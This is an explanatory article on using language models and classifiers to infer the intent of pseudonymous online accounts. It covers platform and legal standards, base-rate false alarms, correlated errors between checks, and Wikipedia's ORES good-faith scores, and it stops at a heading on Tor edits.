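# Inferring the intent of pseudonymous online accounts with language models

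## What it means to infer intent from an account's text

Intent inference means using a person's text, behaviour or answers to questions to estimate what they are trying to achieve. Moderators, software projects, AI companies and governments now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, for part of this work. Much of the work concerns pseudonymous accounts, which have a lasting name and a history but no public link to a legal identity.

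Suppose a pseudonymous account posts this question on a forum: "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" The example comes from *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its chatbot Claude should behave. Anthropic imagines 1,000 users sending Claude this question. Some may want to hurt somebody. Most are probably curious or want to know which chemicals to keep apart at home, and one or two might be writing a crime novel. Because they all typed the same words, a reader can't tell them apart from the text. Anthropic's solution is to treat the reply as a policy for all 1,000 users, which in this case means explaining which chemicals not to mix and why. A moderator deciding whether to ban one account can't use this approach, because the decision is about that account alone.

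Who the author is, what the author is like and what the author wants are separate questions that call for different evidence. Deanonymisation means linking the account to a real person or to the same person's other accounts, and it requires something to compare the account with, such as a second body of writing. Attribute inference means estimating personal facts like location, job or political opinion. The clues appear in ordinary posts (a tram line, a spelling, a complaint about a shift), and there is usually a stable fact to check the guess against. Intent may last only an afternoon and leave no trace, and the author may have good reason to hide it. Useful evidence of intent connects an act to a goal: whom the author addressed, what they did next and what they stood to gain.

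Knowing who runs an account helps surprisingly little in inferring what they intend. A moderator who learned that an account belonged to a chemistry teacher in Leeds would still not know why the teacher asked a particular question. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), language models inferred emotions from social media posts only marginally better when given the writers' age group, gender and race. Emotions are not intentions, but both are private states, so these attributes may be weak evidence of intent too. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, tells online services in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) that they do not necessarily need to know who a user is to judge the user's state of mind. If someone has hacked an account, the relevant state of mind is the hacker's.

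Intent also has more than one meaning. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024), in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content*, quote a definition of intention as part belief, part desire and part value. They note that courts often use a more practical standard and look for evidence of purpose or knowledge. A person acts with purpose if they consciously want the result, and with knowledge if they see that it will probably follow and do not care. Someone who posts a stranger's address for a laugh, knowing that harassment is likely, acts with knowledge but not purpose. The aim of intent inference is to establish purpose, which is harder to show than knowledge.

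It also matters whose intent is being inferred, because the person who wrote a hateful message, the person who posted it and the person who shared it may have wanted different things. Ofcom tells services to treat a repost as new content and consider the state of mind of whoever reposted it.

### Why the rules ask about intent

Some platform rules depend on what a user intended as well as what they wrote. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, allows a slur when the speaker quotes it to condemn it or uses it in an empowering way, but Meta may remove the post if the speaker's intention is unclear. Just Security quotes a similar Meta rule on dangerous organisations and events, under which the company may remove unclear humour or a reference without context if the user did not indicate its purpose. TikTok's definition of hate speech includes content that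 "intends to" attack a protected group, and the usual definitions of cyberbullying require the harm to be deliberate.

Under both Meta rules, ambiguity counts against the speaker. UK law sets a different default. Section 192 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires a service to treat content as illegal once it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, "including mental elements", and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. For a bot, the relevant state of mind is that of the person who may be assumed to control it. Without grounds to infer the required state of mind, the service has no legal duty to remove the post, though it may still do so under its own terms. This threshold is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Ofcom concedes that in some cases nobody will ever establish firmly what a poster had in mind. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the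 text Prighter reproduces, includes the user's intention among the factors in a suspension decision only "where it is possible to identify it".

### What detection software does with intent

In *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Abusive Content on Social Media*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) asked whether moderation software reflects platforms' rules. Their survey, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, extends the 2024 preprint. They reviewed major platforms' policies, existing classifications of online abuse, 42 papers from 2016 to 2024 that introduced datasets of abusive posts, and 168 papers on detection algorithms from 2013 to early 2024. The datasets matter because a detector learns from posts that human annotators labelled, and it can hardly learn a distinction the annotators never made.

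Of the 42 datasets, 20 came with instructions or definitions that mentioned intent. Fifteen gave annotators some context, such as the surrounding conversation or profile data, and 14 asked them to identify the target of the abuse. Only three datasets did all three. The detectors did worse. Wang and colleagues listed ten kinds of information beyond a post's basic text that could bear on intent, and the most popular, data about the user, was used in 16 of the 168 papers. Two papers used the rules that the detector was supposed to enforce. Well over half focused on comparing models' performance. Wang and colleagues conclude that research on abuse undervalues intent and often ignores it entirely. That seems right about the detectors but slightly harsh on the datasets, since nearly half of them mention intent, although a mention in the instructions doesn't show that intent got much attention.

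The survey's best-known example is a sentence about housework: "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again." ToxicBERT, a detector from 2020, flags it as toxic and threatening because it takes the words literally. Wang and colleagues also tried a few statements, with and without context, on the language model GPT-3.5 and four other detectors. GPT-3.5's interpretations changed with the context, while the others relied heavily on individual words. A few chosen sentences are weak evidence of error rates, and all of these systems are old. A current chatbot recognises the idiom, but it does so by choosing the most likely meaning. If the sender had attacked the same housemate the week before, the same words would be a threat.

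Wang and colleagues make four recommendations, and they attach a difficulty to each:

- Dataset builders should give annotators context and ask them about intent, using a structured set of questions that they answer before labelling starts. The difficulty is that annotators may then agree less.
- Developers should build detectors that look up relevant context, such as a user's past interactions and the platform's own policy, and that explain their output. Explanations can make a model less efficient, and results that look good in testing often prove too optimistic.
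- Platforms should combine automated detection with reports and feedback from users, along the lines of Community Notes on X or Wikipedia's layers of review. Coordinated groups can abuse such reports, and a narrow set of active users can dominate them.
- Designers should add friction, for example a prompt that asks people what they intend before they post. This runs against business models that depend on effortless sharing.

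They acknowledge that some moderation frameworks judge observable harm or outcomes instead of intent, particularly for misinformation, and they do not claim that intent is the only proper basis for moderation.

OpenAI has moved some way in that direction with its chatbots. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The company's earlier model o3 had learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. It fully answered one wording of a technical request but refused another wording of the same request that only sounded more suspicious. The newer training instead scores the answer, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues found that this made models safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses.

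Intent still matters under the policy, though. A user who announces a wish to blow up a building is refused even information that the policy would otherwise allow. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on triplets of related prompts that differ in intent, found that safety scores for whole triplets were consistently lower than the average for single prompts, so a good average can hide inconsistent treatment of intent. The approach suits a company that controls the answer, but a forum deciding whether an account belongs to a troll or a clumsy newcomer isn't producing an answer that it could make safe. The forum can judge the harm done so far, but to learn what the account's owner is trying to do, it still has to infer intent.

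### Messages, histories and answers

A single message is the easiest evidence to collect and the least intrusive. Sometimes it is enough, because people do state their intentions. Anthropic contrasts a user who asks how to whittle a knife with one who adds that the knife is for killing their sister. Most messages are less explicit. Ofcom points out that a threat between friends may be a joke, and a message on its own does not show whether the sender and recipient are friends. Anyone who wants to hide a purpose can also leave it out, and OpenAI's experience with o3 shows that slight rewording may be enough.

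An account's history adds evidence of repeated behavior, relationships and habits of speech. It can show that the account insults everyone affectionately, or that it has followed one person across forty threads. But it covers only what the account did under this name. A new account has no history, and a patient deceiver can deliberately build a respectable one. Even an honest history records only past conduct, and the person's intent may have changed since.

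Answers to questions are different because the questioner can ask for exactly the information that is missing. Wang and colleagues hope that asking people about their intent as they post would yield potentially reliable evidence. Anthropic is more cautious, noting that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves or their goals, and that some people invent a profession to get help they should not have. It still gives stated reasons some weight because, in its view, even an unverified reason makes an innocent reading more or less likely, and someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows. The reliability of answers presumably depends on the stakes, since someone facing a ban has much more reason to lie than someone explaining why they shared a news story. Experiments that question accounts have to allow for this.

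### The ground-truth problem

To measure how often a system infers intent correctly, researchers need ground truth, which is a record of the actual intent to compare with the system's guesses. Intent is not recorded the way a birthplace is, so they use substitutes.

The most common substitute for knowing someone's intent is a reader's opinion of it. Even OpenAI's evaluation relied on such an opinion, with a model sorting some 9,000 prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious from the prompt alone. Yuan and colleagues, who reported the evaluation, call intent "relatively subjective" and their classifier conservative.

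Researchers can measure how far readers' interpretations differ from authors' own when the authors are willing to help. Li and colleagues collected 729 posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions, or none, each of their own posts expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The researchers compared these labels with the authors' own using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of true labels that the reader finds).

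| Who read the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People who shared the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who differed from the author on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models did better than the people only because they found more of the emotions. When the models named an emotion, they were wrong roughly six times in ten, about as often as the people were. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but no model can recover what an author left out of the post.

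Sarcasm comes closer to intent, since people are sarcastic on purpose. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic and three ordinary tweets of their own, explain the sarcasm, and rephrase the sarcastic tweet plainly. Outside readers recovered the writers' labels with an F1 of 0.616. Detection programs that had reached up to 0.874 on earlier datasets, where the labels came from readers or from hashtags such as #sarcasm, scored at most 0.364 against the writers' own labels. Part of that drop may be because only about one in six of the new tweets was sarcastic, while at least one earlier dataset was evenly balanced, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that the programs had learned what sarcasm looks like to other people. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) found a related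 mismatch in an older dataset, where 217 of 509 tweets that annotators had labelled as not sarcastic carried a tag of the kind people use to mark sarcasm.

Other researchers use a later event as the label, such as a ban, an arrest or the discovery of a fraud. Events are easier to verify than opinions, but they reflect outcomes rather than intent. People who were never caught, or who gave up halfway, count as innocent, and someone whose honest mistake ended badly may count as guilty. An experimenter can avoid this by assigning roles and telling a participant, or a model, to play the saboteur. The label is then certain, but it describes the assigned role, and a volunteer who plays that role for an hour may not write like a person with a real grudge and something to lose.

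Asking the author, as Li and colleagues and Oprea and Magdy did, probably comes closest, but the answer is still a recollection, sometimes of a post many months old. This method also works only for intentions that people are willing to admit, so fraudsters' replies to a survey like iSarcasm's could not be trusted. When a developer reports that a system detects malicious intent with some accuracy, the figure therefore measures agreement with one of these substitutes, and its value depends on which one was used.

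### What more context costs

More context is the obvious remedy, and it does change readers' judgements. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) had crowd workers label the same 8,018 tweets with and without the preceding conversation. They called 18% of the tweets abusive without it and 10% with it, and only 6% where the conversation ran to more than five tweets. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) compares this result with an earlier study of 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, in which context changed 5% of the labels, mostly towards toxic. The Wikipedia annotators saw only the title and the previous comment, which may account for some of the difference. It is reasonable to think that someone who has seen the whole conversation understands it better, but neither study shows that the new labels were more accurate, because both compare readers with other readers without knowing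 what the writers intended.

Context can also reduce agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues warn that people with different backgrounds will interpret the same additional material differently, but also that some disagreement comes from having too little context. The crowd workers in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* saw the full conversation and still agreed on 85.6% of labels, so context does not inevitably reduce agreement. Dataset builders treat high agreement as a sign of quality, but they can also get it by showing annotators a single sentence that they all misread in the same way.

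The harm to privacy is harder to remove through better engineering. Ofcom tells services to process only the personal data a judgement needs, which may be less than everything available. But the account history needed to tell whether a threat was a joke also contains hints about where its author lives, works and votes, and enough of it may allow somebody to link the account to a person. Moderators cannot know before reading a history whether it is innocent. When the intention they are looking for is rare, nearly all histories will be innocent, as will most of the accounts that even a fairly accurate detector flags.

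## Why searches for rare intentions raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who joined to do harm. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of those 100. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 accounts. The moderators receive a list of 10,089 accounts, of which 90 are hostile, so precision is about 0.9%. If they banned everyone on the list, they would ban about 111 innocent people for every hostile one.

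The same sum works for any detector. Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Hostile accounts that the detector flags make up a share *rp* of all accounts, and innocent accounts that it flags make up a share *f*(1 − *p*), so:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Better recall barely improves precision when *p* is tiny. A detector that caught all 100 hostile accounts would still have a precision of only 1%. The false-positive rate has to fall instead. For half the flagged accounts to be hostile, a detector that caught 90 hostile accounts could flag only 90 innocent ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one innocent account in 11,000.

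Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the formula to study the tools that US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. Dividing *r* by *f* gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a true case than an innocent one. For a precision of one half, this ratio has to equal (1 − *p*)/*p*. The required ratio is 99 when the base rate is 1%, and 9,999 on the imaginary platform, where the detector's ratio is 90. The court tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6, according to published evidence. Rescaling a tool's scores to match observed frequencies doesn't help, because it keeps people in the same order, so the cut-offs still divide them into the same groups.

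Screening for spies with lie detectors is a close precedent, since spies are rare and have good reason to hide their intentions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered 10,000 US government employees, 20 of them serious security violators, and assumed a test more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. If the test were set to catch 16 of the 20, it would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees. False alarms make up a much smaller share of the people flagged in a criminal investigation, where more of the suspects are likely to be guilty. The Council also considered a less accurate test that catches half the guilty. It calculated that about 81% of the people flagged would be guilty if half the suspects were, compared with about 0.4% if one employee in 1,000 were.

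Those figures come from a model, but the evidence on suicide prediction comes from real patients. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and found pooled likelihood ratios of about 6 to 10. They calculate a precision of 0.06% to 0.10% in the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, the same as the base rate of hostile accounts in the example. By comparison, the likelihood ratio of 90 assumed for the detector of hostile intent is generous.

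### Why test scores look so much better

Developers rarely test a detector on a million accounts with 100 hostile ones among them, because it is easier to collect 1,000 examples of each kind. On that balanced set, the same detector flags 900 hostile accounts and 10 innocent ones, for a precision of 98.9% and an F1 of 0.94. On the platform, its F1 is 0.02 because so few accounts are hostile.

Two of the studies that Spittal and colleagues list show how precision falls when the behavior being predicted is rare. One tested an algorithm on 600 children from emergency departments, nearly half of whom had harmed themselves, and the algorithm's precision was 90.3%. Another tried to predict suicide among 3.6 million mental health patients, with a precision of 0.3%. Their likelihood ratios were almost the same, at 10.4 and 11.0. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar illustration, in which the precision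 of a detector of AI-written essays rises from about 16% to 95% when only the base rate changes.

Moderation datasets have this problem too. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that hate speech made up 0.16% of a representative sample of Nigerian tweets, compared with 31% of the usual English test sets. Average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was only 34% on the representative data. *HateDay* (2024) found that standard tests overestimated performance in many other languages and countries. The problem gets worse at scale. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes a program for finding web pages in a rare language, with 99% precision and recall on balanced data. Run on 100 billion documents with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would find 9,900 of the 10,000 pages in that language but also wrongly flag 10 million others.

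Some developers instead report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random true case higher than a random innocent one. This measure doesn't depend on the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Precision also depended on which innocent cases were in the test, because several detectors flagged deliberately difficult ones more often than ordinary ones. For intent, the difficult cases are crime novelists and friends who jokingly threaten each other. A test set of randomly chosen innocent accounts may contain hardly any of them.

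Publishing recall and the false-positive rate separately would let each platform calculate precision using its own base rate. But a small test can't establish a false-positive rate as low as the example requires. If a detector flags none of 1,000 innocent accounts, its real false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean a precision of about 3% on the platform in the example.

### Checking the flagged accounts again

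A second check on the 10,089 flagged accounts helps much more if its errors are independent of the detector's. If they are, and the check has the same recall and false-positive rate as the detector, it keeps 81 of the 90 hostile accounts and only about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. Precision rises to about 45%, and the odds that a flagged account is hostile increase 90-fold. If the check instead repeats half of the detector's false positives, about 5,000 innocent accounts remain, precision is only about 1.6%, and the odds increase 1.8-fold.

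There are good reasons to expect shared errors. Two models that read the same post see the same misleading words and lack the same missing context. They have probably learned from much of the same text, and perhaps from labels by readers who made the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the result. If two checks have false-positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of innocent cases that both get wrong is:

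*f*₁*f*₂ + ρ√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both will be wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, but this can be as high as 5% if they aren't. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families rather than the same one reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. These models made far more errors than the imaginary detector, so the correlations may not carry over, but they give some idea of how much a second model might help.

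| Checks that flag the account | Hostile accounts | Innocent accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Detector and second check, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Same, correlation of 0.01 | 81 | 199 | 29% |
| Same, correlation of 0.26 | 81 | 2,674 | 2.9% |
| Same, half the false positives repeated | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible, doubles the number of innocent accounts that get through.

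Adding more models doesn't seem to solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including many of the strongest of mid-2026. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted, though that result rests on just 17 problems. Better models won't necessarily be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. None of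 these experiments was about intent, but shared errors seem if anything more likely there, because the right answer is often missing from the text.

A human reviewer's second opinion is less useful if the reviewer sees the model's verdict first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study with nine readers. False AI marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but did not change the share for very experienced readers.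 Moderators may find it harder to gain such experience because they seldom learn whether they judged someone's intentions correctly. A fluent written explanation might sway them even more than a mark on a scan, although the review found no study that tested this directly.

The National Research Council warned of the same effect among polygraph examiners. Examiners who saw earlier examiners' results would agree more often, and the final decision would probably be less accurate. As a simple precaution, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the model's score or reasons. Looking at different evidence, such as what the account did after the suspicious post, should help more than having someone else read the same evidence.

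### How errors build up over a history

A long posting history can show that an apparent threat was a joke between friends, but it also gives a detector more chances to be wrong. Suppose the detector reads posts one at a time and wrongly flags one innocent post in 1,000. If the errors are independent, an innocent person with 1,000 posts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being flagged at least once. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one post in 100,000.

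Breast cancer screening shows the same accumulation in practice. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) studied about 900,000 women in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*. An annual digital mammogram led to a false recall 8.2% of the time, and they estimated that 56.3% of women screened annually would have at least one false recall over ten years. This is close to the 57.5% expected if errors were independent. Errors on one person's posts are probably less independent. Someone who often jokes about violence may be falsely flagged dozens of times, while someone who posts about gardening is never flagged. Fewer people would then be falsely flagged than if errors were independent, but the same people would be flagged repeatedly.

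Requiring several flags still leaves many false alarms. Under a five-flag rule, about 3,700 of a million innocent people with 1,000 posts each would reach five flags by chance. Among innocent people with 5,000 posts each, 56% would, so a fixed threshold wrongly flags a community's most active members more often. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which a system checks each person against 1,000 suspicious attributes and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The probability that an innocent person matches 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if matching any 15 is enough, the system flags about 226 of a million innocent people.

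Closer monitoring of one group has a similar effect. Pollanen's 2026 paper shows, in a simplified model, that if the authorities record more warning signs about innocent members of one group, the best achievable precision is lower for that group, even when its members offend no more often than anyone else. On a platform, this might happen to people whom others report often because they are unpopular.

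A current language model can read an account's whole history at once and return a single verdict, so errors don't add up post by post. The relevant error rate is then the rate per account, but if the platform rescans every account each month, errors start to accumulate across scans, as they do with repeated mammograms.

### Setting the threshold by cost

How sure a moderator needs to be before acting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let *q* be the probability that an account is hostile, *C* the harm of acting against an innocent person and *M* the harm of leaving a hostile account alone. The expected harm is (1 − *q*)*C* from acting and *qM* from doing nothing, so acting is better when *q* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *M*). If a wrongful ban is as bad as a missed hostile account, the threshold is 50%, and if it is nine times as bad, 90%. If the action is only a brief look by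 a moderator, and doing this to an innocent account is a thousandth as bad as a miss, the threshold is about 0.1%. The same score can therefore be high enough for a review but far too low for a ban, let alone a report to the police.

The National Research Council treated *C* and *M*, which no detector can supply, as value judgements for elected officials or their appointees. It noted that they vary with the job, since wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist probably does more harm than wrongly rejecting a baggage screener. Moderators have to make similar judgements, and making them openly would be better than accepting the software's default cut-off.

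Raising the threshold for flagging someone reduces false positives but misses more real cases. *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, from the National Academies Press, gives figures for a fairly accurate test when one person in 1,000 is a serious security risk. A threshold that catches 80% of these people produces 208 false positives for each true positive. One that catches 50% produces 70, and one that catches 20% produces 20 but misses four out of five of the people the test was meant to find.

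Ranking accounts for review is less demanding than deciding which ones to ban, because the scores only have to be in a useful order. Reviewers can start with the highest score and stop when they run out of time. On the imaginary platform, the flagged 1% of accounts contains 90% of the hostile ones, which greatly helps reviewers decide where to look. But a flag is much less informative about any one account. *Suicide risk assessment* describes a study in which people who thought about suicide almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as people who never thought about it, but their risk was still only 10 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 3,000.

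### When low precision is acceptable

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that a prediction tool's low precision may not matter if a flag does no harm and the response brings other benefits. They cite an economic analysis of US primary care in which a tool for predicting suicide attempts needed a precision of only 0.8% to make safety planning and phone calls worth the money, and 1.7% for a course of therapy. The imaginary detector's 0.9% would be high enough for the phone calls but not for therapy.

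This argument is good for healthcare but applies only partly to the search for hostile accounts. A phone call may help even a person who was never going to attempt suicide, but an innocent user gains nothing from a moderator's suspicion. Review can also take a long time. At ten minutes per account, reviewing the list of 10,089 would take about 1,680 hours, close to a year of full-time work, and would find at most 90 hostile accounts. *NaijaHate* describes reviewing 1% of posts as feasible in a community the size of Nigerian Twitter, but says that in larger ones it would be expensive and would harm the reviewers.

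Reviewers also make mistakes, and nearly all the accounts they review are innocent. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent accounts, they punish about 100 people, more than the number of hostile accounts on the list. Seyedsalehi and Fazel acknowledge the risk of "alarm fatigue". A moderator who has just cleared a hundred accounts in a row may well clear the next one without reading it carefully.

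Suspicion can do damage before anyone decides whether a person did something wrong. The National Research Council recounts that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were effectively suspended, some for years, which devastated morale. A platform does something similar if it limits an account's reach while a review is pending or leaves an old flag where other moderators can see it. Low precision is much easier to defend when moderators would have read the posts anyway and the score changes only the reading order.

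### The cases nobody sees

If moderators check only flagged accounts, they can measure precision but not recall. On the imaginary platform, they confirm 90 hostile accounts and never look at the 10 that the detector missed. Their records would look the same if there had been 1,000 hostile accounts and the detector had missed 910. The base rate is just as uncertain, because anyone estimating it can count only the hostile accounts that somebody caught.

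Agencies that used polygraph screening did not normally investigate people who passed, and the National Research Council found a widespread belief among officials that passing cleared a person of suspicion. The Council judged that if Robert Hanssen had taken three polygraph tests during 15 years of spying on the FBI from within, they would most likely not have exposed him before he did considerable damage. Retraining a detector on confirmed cases could make it keep missing other kinds of account, since it would learn more about the kind it already finds.

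The remedy is to review some unflagged accounts as well, preferably mixed in with the flagged ones so that reviewers don't know which is which. But hostile accounts are so rare that a random sample has to be very large to be likely to include one. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 10 missed accounts, moderators would need to check about 256,000 of the unflagged ones. If they checked 1,000 and found none, they still couldn't rule out nearly 3,000 missed hostile accounts. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold should find more for the same effort, but a hostile account that looks nothing like those already caught will probably score very low and be missed by that sample too.

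## Wikipedia's good-faith score for edits

English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day, and they go live before anyone checks them. Volunteers called patrollers look through new edits and undo, or revert, the bad ones. In *ORES*, Halfaker and Geiger (2020) calculate that checking every edit to every language edition, at ten a minute, would take 483 hours of work a day. A model that safely sets aside 90% of the edits would cut this to about 48 hours.

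From about 2015, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns Wikipedia's servers, ran a public service called ORES (Objective Revision Evaluation Service). Any program could send it the number of an edit and receive scores. One score estimated whether the edit was damaging, and another whether the editor had made it in good faith.

Earlier tools treated all bad edits as a single problem. As Wikipedia grew very quickly between 2005 and 2007, patrollers came to rely on prediction software and ready-made warning messages. Halfaker and Geiger describe how this reliance made the site much less welcoming to newcomers, and link it to a steady decline in the number of editors. When ORES's developers asked patrollers what the new models should predict, they learned that patrollers wanted to respond very differently to different kinds of damage.

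### Damaging but well meant

Suppose a new editor sees that the article on her town still names the previous mayor. She adds the new mayor's name without a source and accidentally deletes half of the information box. Another new editor replaces the mayor's name with an insult. Both edits damage the article, and a patroller would probably revert both. The second editor should get a warning, and a block if they do it again. The first editor was right about the mayor and needs someone to restore the box and show her how to cite a source.

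A newcomer who gets a vandal's warning for an honest mistake may well give up. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) cites research showing that newcomers are less likely to stay after a revert, especially when nobody clearly explains it. A damage score can't help a patroller decide how to respond, because it should be high for both damaging mistakes and vandalism. With a separate good-faith score, patrollers could search for honest mistakes, concentrate on vandalism, or look at all damaging edits together.

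### How ORES produced its scores

Volunteers labeled the training edits in an interface called Wiki Labels, marking whether each one was damaging and whether it looked well meant. The interface hid all information about the editor to reduce bias against particular kinds of people. Nobody asked the editors what they had intended, so the good-faith score predicted how an experienced Wikipedian would judge the edit.

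ORES then turned each edit into a list of measurements, or features. Tran, Hill and colleagues count 24 of them for English Wikipedia in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019). Some covered the text, such as swear words, informal language, repeated characters, and the references and links the editor added or removed. Others covered the editor, including whether the account was new or belonged to an administrator. ORES couldn't check facts or follow arguments, and its word lists caused some mistakes. For example, "ha" usually means laughter in English, which suggests a bad edit, but in Italian it means "has". Italian patrollers noticed the problem within hours of starting a shared list of false alarms, and the developers removed the word from the Italian version.

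The later models used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Halfaker and Geiger give test results for the English damage model on 19,445 edits, of which 743, or 3.8%, were damaging. At its default setting, the model caught 55.5% of the damaging edits. Of the edits it flagged, 66% were not damaging, even though damaging edits are hundreds of times more common than the hostile accounts on the imaginary platform in the previous section.

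Each tool could have its own score threshold for flagging edits. A typical setting for patrollers caught 75% of damaging edits and let them skip 88% of all edits, although only about one in five flagged edits was damaging. For bots that revert edits without human review, ORES's recommended threshold had at least 90% precision. By ORES's own estimates, reproduced by Tran and colleagues, that threshold would catch only 4.5% of damaging edits. The developers warned in *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, that a raw score of 0.955 did not mean a 95.5% chance that the edit was damaging.

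Patrollers mostly saw the scores on Recent Changes, the page that lists new edits. The Foundation began redesigning it in 2016 so that patrollers could combine the damage and good-faith scores with other filters. MediaWiki's help page for these tools, *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, calls the two kinds of prediction "Quality" and "Intent", though the "Intent" prediction is only an estimate based on 24 features of one edit.

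Volunteers also built bots that used the scores. On Spanish Wikipedia, a bot called PatruBOT reverted every new edit whose damage score passed a threshold, which its author had set far too low. Confused editors wrote to the ORES team to ask why ORES had rated their work poorly. Spanish Wikipedians then worked together to check the bot's reverts, agreed that it made too many mistakes, and had an administrator block it. Its successor, SeroBOT, used a higher threshold.

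The ORES team left such decisions to each community but did not intend to build every model people asked for. It was comfortable inferring intent from edits, but not personal attributes. Halfaker and Geiger say that a model guessing an anonymous editor's demographic profile from their edits would contradict the team's values, because it would threaten privacy and could enable discrimination.

### The same edits from different editors

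Soon after ORES launched, users complained that it was biased against anonymous editors, who edit without logging in. ORES let the developers test this directly by changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. In one example from Halfaker and Geiger, an edit's damage score was 0.061 if the editor was registered and 0.088 if anonymous.

They then rescored a whole test set as if every edit came from an anonymous editor, and again as if every edit came from a newly registered one. ORES was then using a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features and is simpler than a gradient boosting model. It flagged nearly all the edits as damaging in both cases. A gradient boosting model could still tell damaging edits from harmless ones, and the developers adopted that method. Both models had seemed to work with the editors' real details, apart from an odd cluster of harmless edits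 that the support vector machine scored at around 0.8. An ordinary accuracy test might therefore have missed most of the problem.

Hiding the editors from the labellers didn't prevent this, because the model still had information about them. Anonymous and new editors cause more damage on average, so a model trained for accuracy will learn to give their edits lower scores. That may even improve its predictions of intent, since an unexplained change to a date is probably more suspicious from a newcomer than from someone with 10,000 good edits. But a careful newcomer then starts with a worse score because of what other newcomers did.

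Gradient boosting reduced the bias but did not remove it. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, tested ORES on a week of edits from July 2022. ORES flagged anonymous edits at 20 times the rate of registered editors' edits, while patrollers had reverted anonymous edits at about eight times the rate of registered ones.

### Edits made through Tor

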